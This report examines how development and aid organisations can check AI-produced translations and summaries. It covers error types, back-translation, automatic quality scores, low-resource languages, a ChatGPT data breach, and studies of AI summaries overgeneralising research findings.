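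A reader would hardly notice this slip in ordinary correspondence, but in an asylum claim it reportedly led to a refusal. The evidence for this case is limited. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* lists the translation error as alleged and relies on a single press report, and the translator's organisation campaigns against unsupervised machine translation. The tool also dates from 2020 or earlier. But the OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* (2023) also records press accounts of tools that turned names into months and gave the wrong cities, and links such errors to refusals and prolonged detention. In 2025, Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* still described asylum refusals over "inconsistencies" that AI translation had created.

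Even casual writing can later be used as evidence. ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators* reports that US immigration officials used Google Translate to examine refugees' social media posts. The refugees presumably didn't consider how a machine would translate their slang when they wrote those posts.

In development work, numbers are especially easy to reuse. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, has piloted AI-assisted translation to make more local-language reporting available. It also regards the figures in humanitarian reports, such as the number of people displaced, as valuable data. Suppose a translation of a flood report changes 40,000 people "affected" to 40,000 "displaced". A reader of the full report might see from the next paragraph that most of them are still at home. Someone who copies only the number into a spreadsheet won't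 see that, and a planner may later use the number to order tents.

An organisation that checked every text as if it might one day appear in court would save no time, and would be guessing at uses that mostly never happen. It makes more sense for the person who reuses a text to do the extra checking, because she knows what she now needs it for. McElhinney and colleagues partly share this view, advising organisations to reassess the risk whenever someone reuses an output beyond its original scope.

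This works only if the second user knows that AI produced the text and can find the original. WHO's disclaimer would help her if she had the whole document, but a label at the top of a page is lost when someone copies a number into a spreadsheet. Organisations can also predict some reuse. Complaints, interview notes, minutes and situation reports are written partly so that other people can rely on them later, so what happens in the first week isn't enough to judge their stakes.

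### People outside the decision

When staff judge a translation to be low-stakes, they tend to think of the losses that they or their employer would notice. In the foreword to *SAFE AI*, two directors at the British Foreign Office write that in humanitarian work, the people with the least power to challenge a failure suffer its consequences. McElhinney and colleagues quote a participant in a consultation at Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya: "We need to be involved in decisions because we refugees are the ones affected."

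It would be impractical to consult refugees about every donor report, and delay can hurt them too. Lacombe Lavigne, in *Can artificial intelligence provide leverage for local organisations?*, argues that local aid groups can avoid the most significant risks by using AI first for administrative work. These groups receive only 3–5% of aid funding, and he thinks the paperwork donors demand is one reason. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, volunteer networks that have helped more than 11.5 million people since the civil war began in 2023, use AI to meet donors' requirements. If volunteers had to write those reports without AI, they would have less time to organise food and evacuations, and people in Sudan would lose that help without having a say in it either.

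This is a strong argument for using AI on proposals and accounts. It is weaker for documents that describe what people need or repeat what they said, because donors and officials act on them. Some of these documents, such as asylum applications, are also administrative paperwork. According to Lacombe Lavigne, only 23% of humanitarian organisations have policies or training on AI, so many may not have settled what counts as administrative. When a text speaks for affected people or tells them what to do, a colleague who works with them should at least have a chance to object to classifying it as administrative. A short conversation is enough for this, and a small charity can manage that more easily than a formal consultation.

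### Why so few cases come to light

There are few recorded cases of harm from routine AI text in development organisations. The best-documented examples come from American disaster relief and the asylum system, and the disaster relief case, in Alaska, involved copied phrases, not AI. No development bank or UN agency appears to have publicly traced a measured loss to an AI translation or summary.

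A lack of press reports about harmful errors is weak evidence of safety. If only one harmful error in a hundred reached the press, there would still be about a 60% chance that a sector with fifty such errors had none reported. The true reporting rate is unknown, but there is good reason to expect it to be low. A farmer who follows mistranslated advice and loses part of his crop, for example, may blame the weather. The Alaskan errors became public because a local radio station employed a Yup'ik translator and a reporter pursued the story, and many places that receive aid have neither.

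Some losses also go unrecorded. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The language factor*, which draws on the experience of Translators without Borders, notes that people who don't understand the language of an aid operation face greater risks. Someone who never registers for help because she couldn't understand the notice doesn't appear in the complaints file or the list of rejected applications.

### Confidential data and reputation

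Checking everything an AI tool produces does not prevent harm from the data entered into it. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary staff member at the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority, an Australian flood recovery agency, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet contained data on 2,031 people connected with a programme for flood-prone homes, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. The authority had not approved the tool for this use.

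The upload was a breach even if everything ChatGPT produced from the spreadsheet was correct. The authority found no evidence that anyone had made the data public, but it had to contact the people affected, pay for a forensic investigation and commission an independent review. Dissent (2025) points out in *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims’ data to ChatGPT* that the public learned of the breach more than six months after the upload.

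The villager's complaint carries the same risk. It may name him, his family and the official he accuses, and an assistant who pastes it into a free translation tool sends all of this to an outside company before anyone reads the translation. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, advises its translation teams not to put personal, sensitive, embargoed or unpublished content into external tools. WHO requires a contract with the supplier even for internal translation, unless its own language team approves an exception. A contract can limit what the supplier does with the data, but it doesn't help if staff use private accounts.

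An error damages an organisation's reputation only if people see it. In April 2023 the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto condemning the Taliban's ban on women working. Pashto speakers ridiculed the language, some said that not one sentence was legible, and the embassy deleted the post. Rest of World does not establish whether a machine had translated it. By the criteria used for the registration page, the error reached many people, but they noticed it quickly and the embassy could withdraw the post. The embassy itself suffered much of the damage, as Deloitte did when readers found invented citations in reports it had written for governments.

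Organisations may give too much weight to their reputation when deciding what to check, because it is the loss they feel most directly. They would then spend their translators' time on press notices and leave complaints to machine translation. For an aid agency, the more serious damage to reputation may be among the people it serves. Someone who has received one nonsensical notice may not read the next, even if it correctly tells her to leave before a flood.

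## Translation: which errors occur and who can find them

An organisation that translates with AI usually works in three steps. The tool produces a draft in seconds. Someone who reads both languages then corrects the draft against the original, which translators call post-editing. Finally, a colleague reads the translation without the original to check whether it makes sense.

Post-editing can be light or full. In a light edit, the post-editor corrects errors of meaning and leaves clumsy sentences alone, which may be enough for an internal email. In a full edit, she also improves style and terms until the text is good enough to publish. A light edit is quicker because she rewrites less, but she must still read every sentence in both languages. AI drafts have become smoother and leave her less to rewrite, so a light edit probably saves less time than it used to.

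### Four kinds of error

Suppose a clinic leaflet tells parents to give a child 5 ml of syrup twice a day, and none to babies under six months. Translating "5 ml" as "five spoonfuls" would be a mistranslation, and the child would get five times the dose, because a medicine spoon holds 5 ml. Leaving out the warning about babies would be an omission. An addition would be an instruction that the original doesn't contain, such as to continue until the fever passes. A terminology error is a wrong or inconsistent word for a technical term, such as a name for the syrup that local pharmacists use for another medicine.

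An organisation can reduce terminology errors by giving the tool a glossary, but models don't follow glossaries perfectly. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), from the German university FAU, describes a contest on English-Turkish scientific texts that included correcting translations with a glossary. A small model trained for the job beat GPT-5.2, the best model the organisers used for comparison, but models were still much worse than human experts at using the terms the experts wanted. Aid agencies have many terms like this, including "safeguarding" and "cash transfer", and a donor who sees one term translated in two ways may think the translations refer to different programmes.

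Professional reviewers also grade how serious each error is. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme, they mark the faulty words and assign each error a category and a severity. A translation generally loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The total is useful for comparing tools over thousands of sentences but a poor guide to whether one leaflet is safe. A leaflet with six punctuation slips loses 6 points and ranks below one whose only error is a wrong dose, which loses 5. A health charity should read the list of major errors before it looks at the total.

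Researchers often use a simpler scheme in which reviewers mark errors as minor or major, without categories, then rate the passage from 0 to 100. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, used it for its 2026 tests. According to *In the Blind* (2026), reviewers marked 561,481 errors in translations from 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them major. Whether a major error has serious consequences depends on what readers do with the text, but the figure suggests that the errors today's tools make are not mostly stylistic.

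### Why smooth sentences are harder to check

Older tools often garbled the sentence around an error, which at least warned the reader. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a hospital discharge note that Google Translate had put into Chinese. The translation gave the diagnosis as a "seizure of seizure" and joined the name of a drug to the word "bridge". Bilingual doctors rated the error life-threatening, but anyone who reads Chinese could have seen that something was wrong and asked the hospital.

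A parent would have no reason to question the mistranslated instruction "give five spoonfuls twice a day", since people do take some syrups by the spoonful. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated farm machinery manuals, cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones. A post-editor who works quickly through well-written text may miss errors for a similar reason, because she no longer has to stop to work out what a sentence means.

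### What OKA's translators corrected

The best recent figures on post-editing come from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. 404 Media reports that OKA's website claims AI automates most of the work. But *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by OKA's founder, says that human verification still takes the most time. Both can be true if AI writes most of the words and people spend most of their hours checking them. The founder also noticed that newer language models gave clearer first drafts than traditional translation software, so translators spent less time rewriting and more time comparing claims with sources.

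In late 2025 OKA evaluated 119 articles in 10 language pairs. The translators had spent 1,068 hours on them, or about nine hours an article. There is no matching figure for translation without AI, so we can't calculate the net time saving. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the AI had introduced and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of errors altered the meaning.

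Multiplying these percentages would not give a rate of dangerous errors, because each has a different base. The 27% is a share of the text, the 74% a share of corrections, and the 5–6% a share of errors. Changing one digit and rewriting a paragraph each count as one correction, but they change very different amounts of text. It is also unclear whether the errors in the last figure include faults in the original. We can't work out from these numbers how many meaning-changing errors an average draft contained, which is what an aid agency would most want to know.

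OKA's 5–6% is also hard to reconcile with the WMT reviewers' finding that about half of errors were major. OKA counted changes that translators made while preparing articles for publication, and many of these were presumably matters of wording. WMT's reviewers were looking for faults, and they may have called an error major even if the translation still conveyed the main point. Anyone who quotes either percentage should say which texts and definitions it comes from.

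OKA was reporting on its own programme, although Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association, supported the evaluation. The figures also cover only errors that the translators found. Outside editors later found fabricated citations in some published OKA articles and restricted some of the translators, so the review missed some errors. Still, an organisation trying to make its programme look good would be unlikely to publish that people had to change more than a quarter of the AI text. OKA's founder concludes that nobody should publish this output unreviewed.

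In the case he considers most serious, a translator had added material that was not in the original, with a citation to a page on an unrelated subject. OKA has since told its translators to leave out any sentence whose claims they can't confirm in the cited sources, and not to expand on the original. The ban on additions also makes checking easier, because a reviewer can treat every extra sentence as an error without researching whether it is true.

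### Who can see a wrong dose

A nurse who reads both English and Swahili can compare the two versions of the clinic leaflet and see that "5 ml" has become "five spoonfuls". She would also recognise the wrong name for the syrup. A bilingual accountant would probably catch the dose error but could miss the wrong name. Their manager, who reads only English, can check that the Swahili version has the right number of paragraphs and that the sentence about syrup contains a 5, but finding the 5 would wrongly reassure him that the dose is correct.

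A Swahili reader who knows no English can still help check a translation from English. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) examined 333 errors reported by evaluators and judged that a person could identify 325 of them, or 98%, from the translation alone. This is encouraging for small organisations, which can find a native speaker more easily than a trained translator. But the other eight included 6 of the 149 major errors, and the count excludes errors that no evaluator reported. Someone who sees only the translation can't tell that a warning is missing if the text otherwise reads well, and will recognise a wrong dose, such as five spoonfuls, only if they know the medicine.

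The manager's position is the most common one in development work, where head office writes in English or French and publishes in languages that none of its staff can read. Several tools are meant to let him check the translation anyway.

### Back-translation

The oldest substitute is back-translation, which means translating the text back into its original language and comparing the two versions. If the leaflet comes back with "five spoonfuls", the manager sees the mistake without knowing Swahili. Anyone with a free translation tool can do this in a minute.

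Checking a translation by translating it back into the original language can fail in two ways. A correct translation may come back wrong because the error occurred on the return trip, and the manager then wastes time on a fault that isn't there. More seriously, a wrong translation may come back right. *INVAR-Agri* mentions an early study in which the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfectly after a bad translation, which can happen if the software translates word by word in both directions. A tool that always confuses "grant" and "loan" in some language may do so again on the way back, so the manager sees "grant" while readers of the translation see "loan". Using a different tool for the return trip reduces this risk, but two tools trained on similar text may share the confusion.

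*AskQE* (2025) measured how often errors disappear in back-translation. The researchers planted critical errors in translations, translated these back into the source language, and asked GPT-4 whether each error was still identifiable. It was for 87% of omissions and 90% of altered meanings. Even a manager who compared the original and the back-translation perfectly would therefore miss more than one planted error in ten. The true share may be somewhat different because GPT-4 judged the results.

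People make mistakes when they compare a translation with the original. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. They read official Covid guidance in English and its Spanish translation, and decided whether the Spanish was safe to give to a neighbour or needed a bilingual review first. Ten of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would be right half the time. Each participant decided first without help, then with one of four aids.

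| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed a right decision to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| AI's written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

For the table of questions and answers, an AI model wrote questions about the English text, such as how long to isolate, and answered each from both the original and the back-translation. Participants could easily see where the answers differed. The difference in results between this aid and plain back-translation was small enough to be chance. Both worked better than highlighting errors in the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read.

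People using back-translation still made the wrong decision more than a quarter of the time, and under most conditions they were worse at recognising bad translations than good ones. For an aid agency, missing a bad translation is the more serious error, because a bad leaflet may harm a child, while holding back a good one delays it by a day. *INVAR-Agri* describes a study of 52 users in which back-translation made people more confident in their translations without making the translations any better.

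Back-translation is more useful for deciding which texts a bilingual person should read. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The researchers translated each one back and ranked them by how far the result had drifted from the original. Reviewing the 20% that had drifted most would have caught 67.1% of the major errors, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size. About a third of the major errors would still have been missed. The researchers had deliberately filled the sample with risky passages, so an organisation shouldn't expect the same result on its own texts.

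A score based mainly on how unusual the source passage was did slightly better, catching 71.0%. The two methods mostly caught the same errors: this score caught 147 and the other method 139, with 128 caught by both. A programme officer could try a rough version of this without software by sending unfamiliar texts to a translator and checking repetitive ones, such as near-identical meeting notices, less closely.

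### Automatic scores

A quality estimation program predicts how good a translation is from the translation and its original, without a human translation to compare against. Developers train these programs on past human ratings of translations. The user gets a number or a label within seconds, which makes the method attractive to anyone with many pages to publish.

A program trained to score overall quality is unlikely to give much weight to one wrong word. Two translations of the clinic leaflet that differ only in "5 ml" and "five spoonfuls" are almost identical, so they are likely to get almost identical scores. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) says more generally that these measures track accuracy and fluency but are poor at detecting distortions that change crucial meaning.

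In a randomised experiment in 2023, Mehandru and colleagues compared automatic quality scores with back-translation. They asked 65 doctors who could not read Chinese which translations of 28 sentences from discharge notes they would give to a patient. The doctors with quality scores made better decisions overall when their confidence was taken into account, but those with back-translations detected more of the dangerous errors. One reason may be that the scoring program had rated two of the nine harmful translations as consistent with the original. The software is now old and the study included only nine harmful translations, but an organisation that cares mainly about rare, serious errors would have done better with back-translation.

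The scores are least dependable for languages with little training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested four AI models on these two West African languages. Native Fongbe speakers preferred the translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but COMET, a common automatic measure, gave Gemini the lowest Fongbe score of the four. The highest score went to a small model whose output the researchers had considered too poor to show to native speakers. COMET relies on a language model that was never trained on Fongbe. In this test it had the advantage over quality estimation of human translations to compare with, but some of these translations were faulty, including a supposed Fongbe sentence that was in Chinese.

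*TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) describes a similar problem across African languages. Quality estimators rated the project's machine translations as comparable to human ones, but other measures suggested that translation into these languages was still worse than translation into European and Asian ones. The estimators' training data covered only some of the languages. A charity that trusted such a score could publish poor translations in the belief that they were good.

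### A second AI model as checker

A more recent idea is to ask another language model to compare the two texts and list the differences. This is cheap, and unlike a score, the list gives the manager possible errors to follow up. OKA is testing this, and its founder regards it as a supplement to manual review because AI checking AI is not reliable on its own.

In the largest test, WMT's 2025 contest, described by Lavie and colleagues, tools had to mark the faulty words in translations across 16 language pairs. All the tools used large language models. The organisers compared the tools' marks with a human reviewer's, using a score that falls when a tool misses errors or marks correct text. The best tool averaged 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human reviewer. The tool found only about 11% of the faulty text, and about 28% of what it marked was faulty.

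People often disagree about where an error begins and ends, which is why even the second reviewer scored below 50%. This disagreement also lowers the tools' scores. The 2026 generation of models may do better, but the gap was wide. In another part of the contest, four of the six automatic methods for correcting translations lowered the average quality, as measured by an automatic score.

Language models did much better at ranking whole translation systems than at judging individual passages. An agency could reasonably use a model to check which of three tools translates best into Russian over a thousand sentences, but it shouldn't rely on the same model to confirm that a particular cholera notice is correct.

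People can also trust a model's explanations too much. In the study by Ki and colleagues, participants found the AI's written explanations as helpful as back-translation, but the explanations led them to abandon a correct decision nearly twice as often. The study used Llama 3, which is now well behind the leading models. A better model would give fewer bad explanations, but the manager would still have no way to tell which ones were bad.

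### From Russian to Maasai

The quality of AI translation differs even among the UN's six official languages. In WMT's 2025 tests, human reviewers rated professional translations alongside AI translations, without treating the professional ones as the correct answer. The professional version ranked between 9th and 11th of 19 entries from English into Russian, and between 11th and 13th into Chinese. It alone ranked first into Arabic. The texts were news, stories, speech and social media posts, and the professionals' work may have been below its usual standard, but this is good evidence that AI translation into Russian and Chinese is now strong.

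In the Arabic test, the organisers had asked for Egyptian Arabic, but many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, which reviewers counted as a serious failure. This wouldn't matter in a UN report, because the UN writes its documents in Modern Standard Arabic, but it could matter a lot in a voice message to families in Cairo. The tests didn't include translation into French or Spanish. In a 2019 study cited by Mehandru and colleagues, Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 2% of sentences from discharge notes translated into Spanish and 8% of those translated into Chinese, but the software has changed too much since then for these figures to be a guide.

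Adjovi and colleagues asked native and fluent speakers to rate AI translations from English into Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has 2.3 million. On a five-point scale, the models scored between 4.0 and 4.5 in Hausa but only between 1.0 and 2.2 in Fongbe. GPT-4o Mini did best in Hausa and Gemini in Fongbe, so an organisation can't choose a tool by its results in a neighbouring language. Each rating rests on 50 sentences and three evaluators, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may have improved, but they are unlikely to have closed a gap as wide as the one in Fongbe within a year.

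Fongbe is difficult to translate partly because it marks tone with accents, and a change of tone can turn "harvest" into "build" or "neck". There is also very little training data, with around 47,000 reliable pairs of matching sentences in Fongbe and another language.

In the worst-served languages, errors are often easy to see for anyone who can read the text. WMT's second human reviewers agreed with the first to very different degrees depending on the language:

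| Translation from English into | Best automatic tool | Second human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 35.4% | 93.4% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| Bhojpuri | 8.7% | 57.4% |
| Russian | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Chinese | 8.9% | 12.3% |

In the Maasai translations, reviewers frequently marked the whole passage as wrong, often because the model had made it up, so they had little to disagree about. The errors in the Chinese translations were small and scattered, and two competent reviewers mostly marked different words. A Maasai speaker could therefore reject a bad leaflet after one paragraph, much as a Yup'ik speaker could have rejected FEMA's notices in Alaska. But it takes a patient bilingual specialist to find a single wrong dose in a good Chinese translation.

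Languages that AI translates moderately well, such as Hausa, may pose the greatest risk to a development organisation. The translations are good enough that a hurried reader would accept them, but they probably contain more consequential errors than translations in Russian. Few agencies have a specialist on staff who could find these errors.

### Few checkers where they are most needed

The UN has language staff for its official languages, for which AI translation tends to be good and outside translators are plentiful. Aid agencies need languages such as Fongbe, Maasai or Bhojpuri to reach people who can't use an official language. For these languages, AI tools are weaker and checkers are harder to find. Researchers also struggle to find checkers. For *AFRICAPTION* (2025), a project on image captions in African languages, native speakers supplied 102 ratings in Yoruba, 38 in Igbo, 37 in Hausa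 and only 2 in Ewe.

Even willing speakers may have little practice reading their language. The Fongbe evaluators recruited by Adjovi and colleagues rated their own speaking at 4.6 out of 5, but their reading at 3.0 and their writing at 2.0, because few schools teach the written language. If people recruited through university networks find Fongbe hard to read, many of the parents who receive the clinic leaflet will too. A recording might serve them better, and a Fongbe speaker could check it by listening.

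The shortage may be less severe than these studies suggest. One research team found it so hard to recruit that it collected only two ratings in Ewe, but millions of people speak the language. An agency that works in Togo probably employs some of them as drivers, nurses or community workers. They may never have worked as translators, and checking takes them away from their own jobs, but unlike any of the automatic substitutes, they can read the text as its audience will.

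The question-and-answer table suggests that a bilingual colleague's time is well spent giving the translated leaflet to someone who hasn't seen the English version and asking how much syrup to give, how often, and which children shouldn't have any. If the person answers five spoonfuls, the agency has found the error in a few minutes, without relying on a back-translation that could hide it. The method finds only errors that the questions cover, so whoever writes the questions has to know which sentences could hurt a child if mistranslated.

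## Summaries and drafts: which errors occur and how to check them

A translation usually keeps the order of the original, so a bilingual checker can compare the two texts sentence by sentence. A summary of a forty-page study may have only five sentences, each drawing on several pages, and leave out most of the study. The checker therefore has to work out which pages to compare with each sentence. If an AI tool wrote a draft without being given a source, the checker has no source text to compare it with.

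### Four kinds of error

Additions and omissions occur in summaries and drafts as well as in translations. But a summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission counts as an error only if readers need the missing part to use the rest correctly. A distortion changes the number, strength or scope of a claim in the source, for example by presenting a result from two districts as a result for a whole country. An invented citation refers to a publication that doesn't exist.

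Invented citations are usually the easiest of these errors to find, because anyone can search for a title online without knowing the subject. Additions are also fairly easy to find, because a checker can search the source for the exact words of a doubtful quotation, or for a paraphrased claim. A distortion takes longer because it comes from a real passage, which the checker has to read together with its qualifications, and these may be several pages away.

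A checker can't detect an omission from the summary alone, so she has to read the source if she doesn't already know it. A full check can therefore take nearly as long as reading the source and summarising it by hand. Suppose she needs 90 minutes to read a study and 20 to summarise it. If she reads the whole study to check an AI summary, the tool saves her at most 20 minutes, and she may spend those on the prompt and the corrections.

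The study's author could spot the omission in five minutes. An organisation that summarises its own evaluations may have the author in the same office, and one that summarises other people's can email the author. Authors know what a summary should contain, but they are not neutral, and some won't object to a summary that overstates the importance of their results.

### A constructed example

The study, abstract and summary below are invented. The abstract reads:

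> We study text-message reminders about infant vaccination in 120 villages in two lowland districts. In half of the villages, chosen at random, clinics sent reminders to mothers for a year. In those villages 66% of infants completed their vaccinations, compared with 60% in the others. The difference was concentrated among families living within 5 km of a clinic. Reminders cost $1.50 per infant. We cannot say whether the effect lasts beyond a year.

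An AI tool produces this summary:

> Text-message reminders increase vaccination. In a trial in 210 villages, they raised the share of infants who completed their vaccinations from 60% to 66%, at a cost of $1.50 per infant. Mothers also reported greater trust in their clinics. A 2021 study by Mensah and Okafor found similar results in a neighbouring country. Governments should send reminders to all mothers.

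Suppose the researchers also explain on page 14 of the study that they left out households without a phone, about a third of those in the villages.

In two minutes, a checker can compare the summary's numbers with the abstract and search for the cited study. In ten, she can also compare every sentence with the abstract, note what the summary omits from it, and search the full text for claims that aren't in the abstract. For a full check, she reads the study.

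| Error in the summary | Kind | Two minutes | Ten minutes | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 villages instead of 120 | Distortion | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The study by Mensah and Okafor | Invented citation | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Mothers' greater trust in clinics | Addition | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A general claim from two districts and one year | Distortion | Missed | Caught | Caught |
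| Advice to governments that the authors didn't give | Addition | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| No mention that the effect was mainly near clinics | Omission | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| No mention of the households without a phone | Omission | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The table assumes a checker who overlooks nothing, though real checkers do miss errors. Even this ideal checker would find only two of the seven errors in the two-minute check, and neither would do much harm. A health ministry would probably make the same decision whether the trial covered 120 villages or 210. The two omissions could lead it to pay for a national scheme that does little for families who live far from a clinic and cannot reach families without a phone. Errors that are easy to find are not always harmless, since a wrong number may be the worst error in a grant proposal.

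The ten-minute check works well here because the researchers are open about distance in the abstract. With a little more time, the checker would do best to read how they chose their sample, where she would find the missing households, and then the limitations section.

Abstracts may also exaggerate a paper's findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections. Someone who checks a summary of a medical paper only against its abstract may therefore approve a claim that the authors tone down in the discussion. The risk appears smaller for papers in development economics, a social science.

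### Overgeneralised findings

VoxDev's complaint that AI sensationalises results fits a pattern that researchers have measured. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models summarise 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They then compared the conclusions in the 4,900 AI summaries with those of the originals.

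They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many or which members (as in "parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result that the researchers had reported in the past tense, or recommended an action. The constructed summary does all three, since it begins with "reminders increase vaccination" and ends with advice to governments.

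Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many more of the AI summaries contained one, both when the prompt only asked for a summary and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

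Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made the models more likely to produce them, but they did not test this. Setting the randomness of the output to its lowest level cut the odds by 76%, but most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change that setting.

The researchers also compared the AI summaries of the 100 full articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Five times the odds is less than five times the probability. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had generalised, the figure for AI would be about 55%. The comparison was demanding because the experts were writing for other experts. A university press office, which has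 reasons to make research sound exciting, might not have done much better than the models.

These figures measure wording, not how often a reader would be misled. One original reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 changed this to "does not significantly increase". That counts as a generalisation, but few readers would be worse off for it. Other changes were more serious. A trial had found that particular weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA called it "an effective and safe treatment option", without giving the doses or the period. Such general claims also need care because, according to *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models interpret them differently. An economist may write "cash transfers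 improve attendance" with one province in mind, while an official reads it as a fact about cash transfers in general.

### What has improved since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models. The closest recent test covers a harder task, in which AI tools search for sources and combine them in a long report. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" to mean stating conclusions more decisively than the cited documents justify. They extracted the main conclusions from each report and had one AI program search the cited documents for support and another for objections. They scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

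A score of 3 or more meant a material overstatement. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research scored that high. Claude did best in the 2025 experiment, so Peters and Chin-Yee's advice at the time to prefer Claude or try older models may no longer be useful, although the two tests measure different things.

A language model did the scoring in the 2026 test, and it may have been too strict. A person who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's findings of material overstatement. Even so, the differences between tools are large enough to matter, and an organisation that uses one of them for evidence reviews should test it on a few studies that its staff know well.

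The researchers also found a likely cause, which is that the tools often cited documents without opening them and relied on the short extracts that a search engine returns. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and instructed them to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, material overstatements fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Supplying only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

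A research officer can copy this method by giving the tool the whole study and asking it to state the place, sample and period with every result. Copyright may stop her from uploading other people's papers, as it stopped K4DD's researchers, but her organisation's own reports don't raise the same problem.

The wording of the question also matters. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing in answers to questions about which of two approaches was more promising, because the tool dropped qualifications in justifying its choice. An official who wants to compare cash transfers with job training would probably get a more cautious answer by asking about the evidence on each separately.

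Newer models can often identify an exaggeration that they would make themselves. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six leading systems on 40 research questions that nobody had yet answered. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and otherwise tended to imply that earlier papers had partly settled the matter. That share rose to 95% when Zyskind built the answers from the model's separate judgements and from checks of each cited paper. A second request, in which the tool compares one claim at a time with the full text, is therefore worth the few minutes it takes. It gives a human checker a list of doubtful claims, though the list may be incomplete.

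Models have become very good at finding specified facts in a single paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts on such structured tasks in cancer research. Hallucinations were rare in the larger models and more frequent in the smaller ones. The models were still weak at criticising a study's methods and identifying contradictions.

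A research officer can make some omissions visible by asking the tool to fill in a form instead of writing a summary. The form should have entries for the sample size, the place, the period, the main effect, the groups for whom it differed, and the people whom the study left out. If the last entry is blank, she knows to check the paper for whom it excluded. With a page number beside each entry, she can check the form in a few minutes and write a five-sentence summary from it. The form won't help with a qualification that nobody thought to ask about.

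### Studies that never reach the summary

A summary of the evidence on a whole topic can omit entire studies, and a checker who reads only the cited papers will not find the missing ones. In *AI for development evaluation*, Alberti and Lineham, of the OECD and the British Foreign Office, warn that AI tools for combining evidence tend to overlook research from the Global South. Developers often train these tools on biomedical databases and English-language publications. The tools also struggle with non-Western languages and unpublished oral evidence.

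Missing relevant studies could bias a brief even if every sentence in it is accurate. A review of school meals in West Africa might rest on four American papers and leave out a dozen evaluations in French by national institutes. Repeating the search with the same tool would probably miss the same studies. Someone who works in the region may notice the omission at once. If no such person is available, searching a specialised collection, such as 3ie's repository of impact evaluations, is a reasonable substitute.

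### Drafts without a source

When an AI tool drafts from notes or documents, a checker can trace each claim back to them, as she would with a summary. If the tool had only a short instruction, she has to find a source for every claim herself. Checking twenty factual claims at three minutes each would take an hour, compared with perhaps twenty minutes if they all came from one report she had open. She also won't find a source for some claims. An untraced figure for school enrolment in a district, for example, may be invented, or it may come from a ministry report that isn't online.

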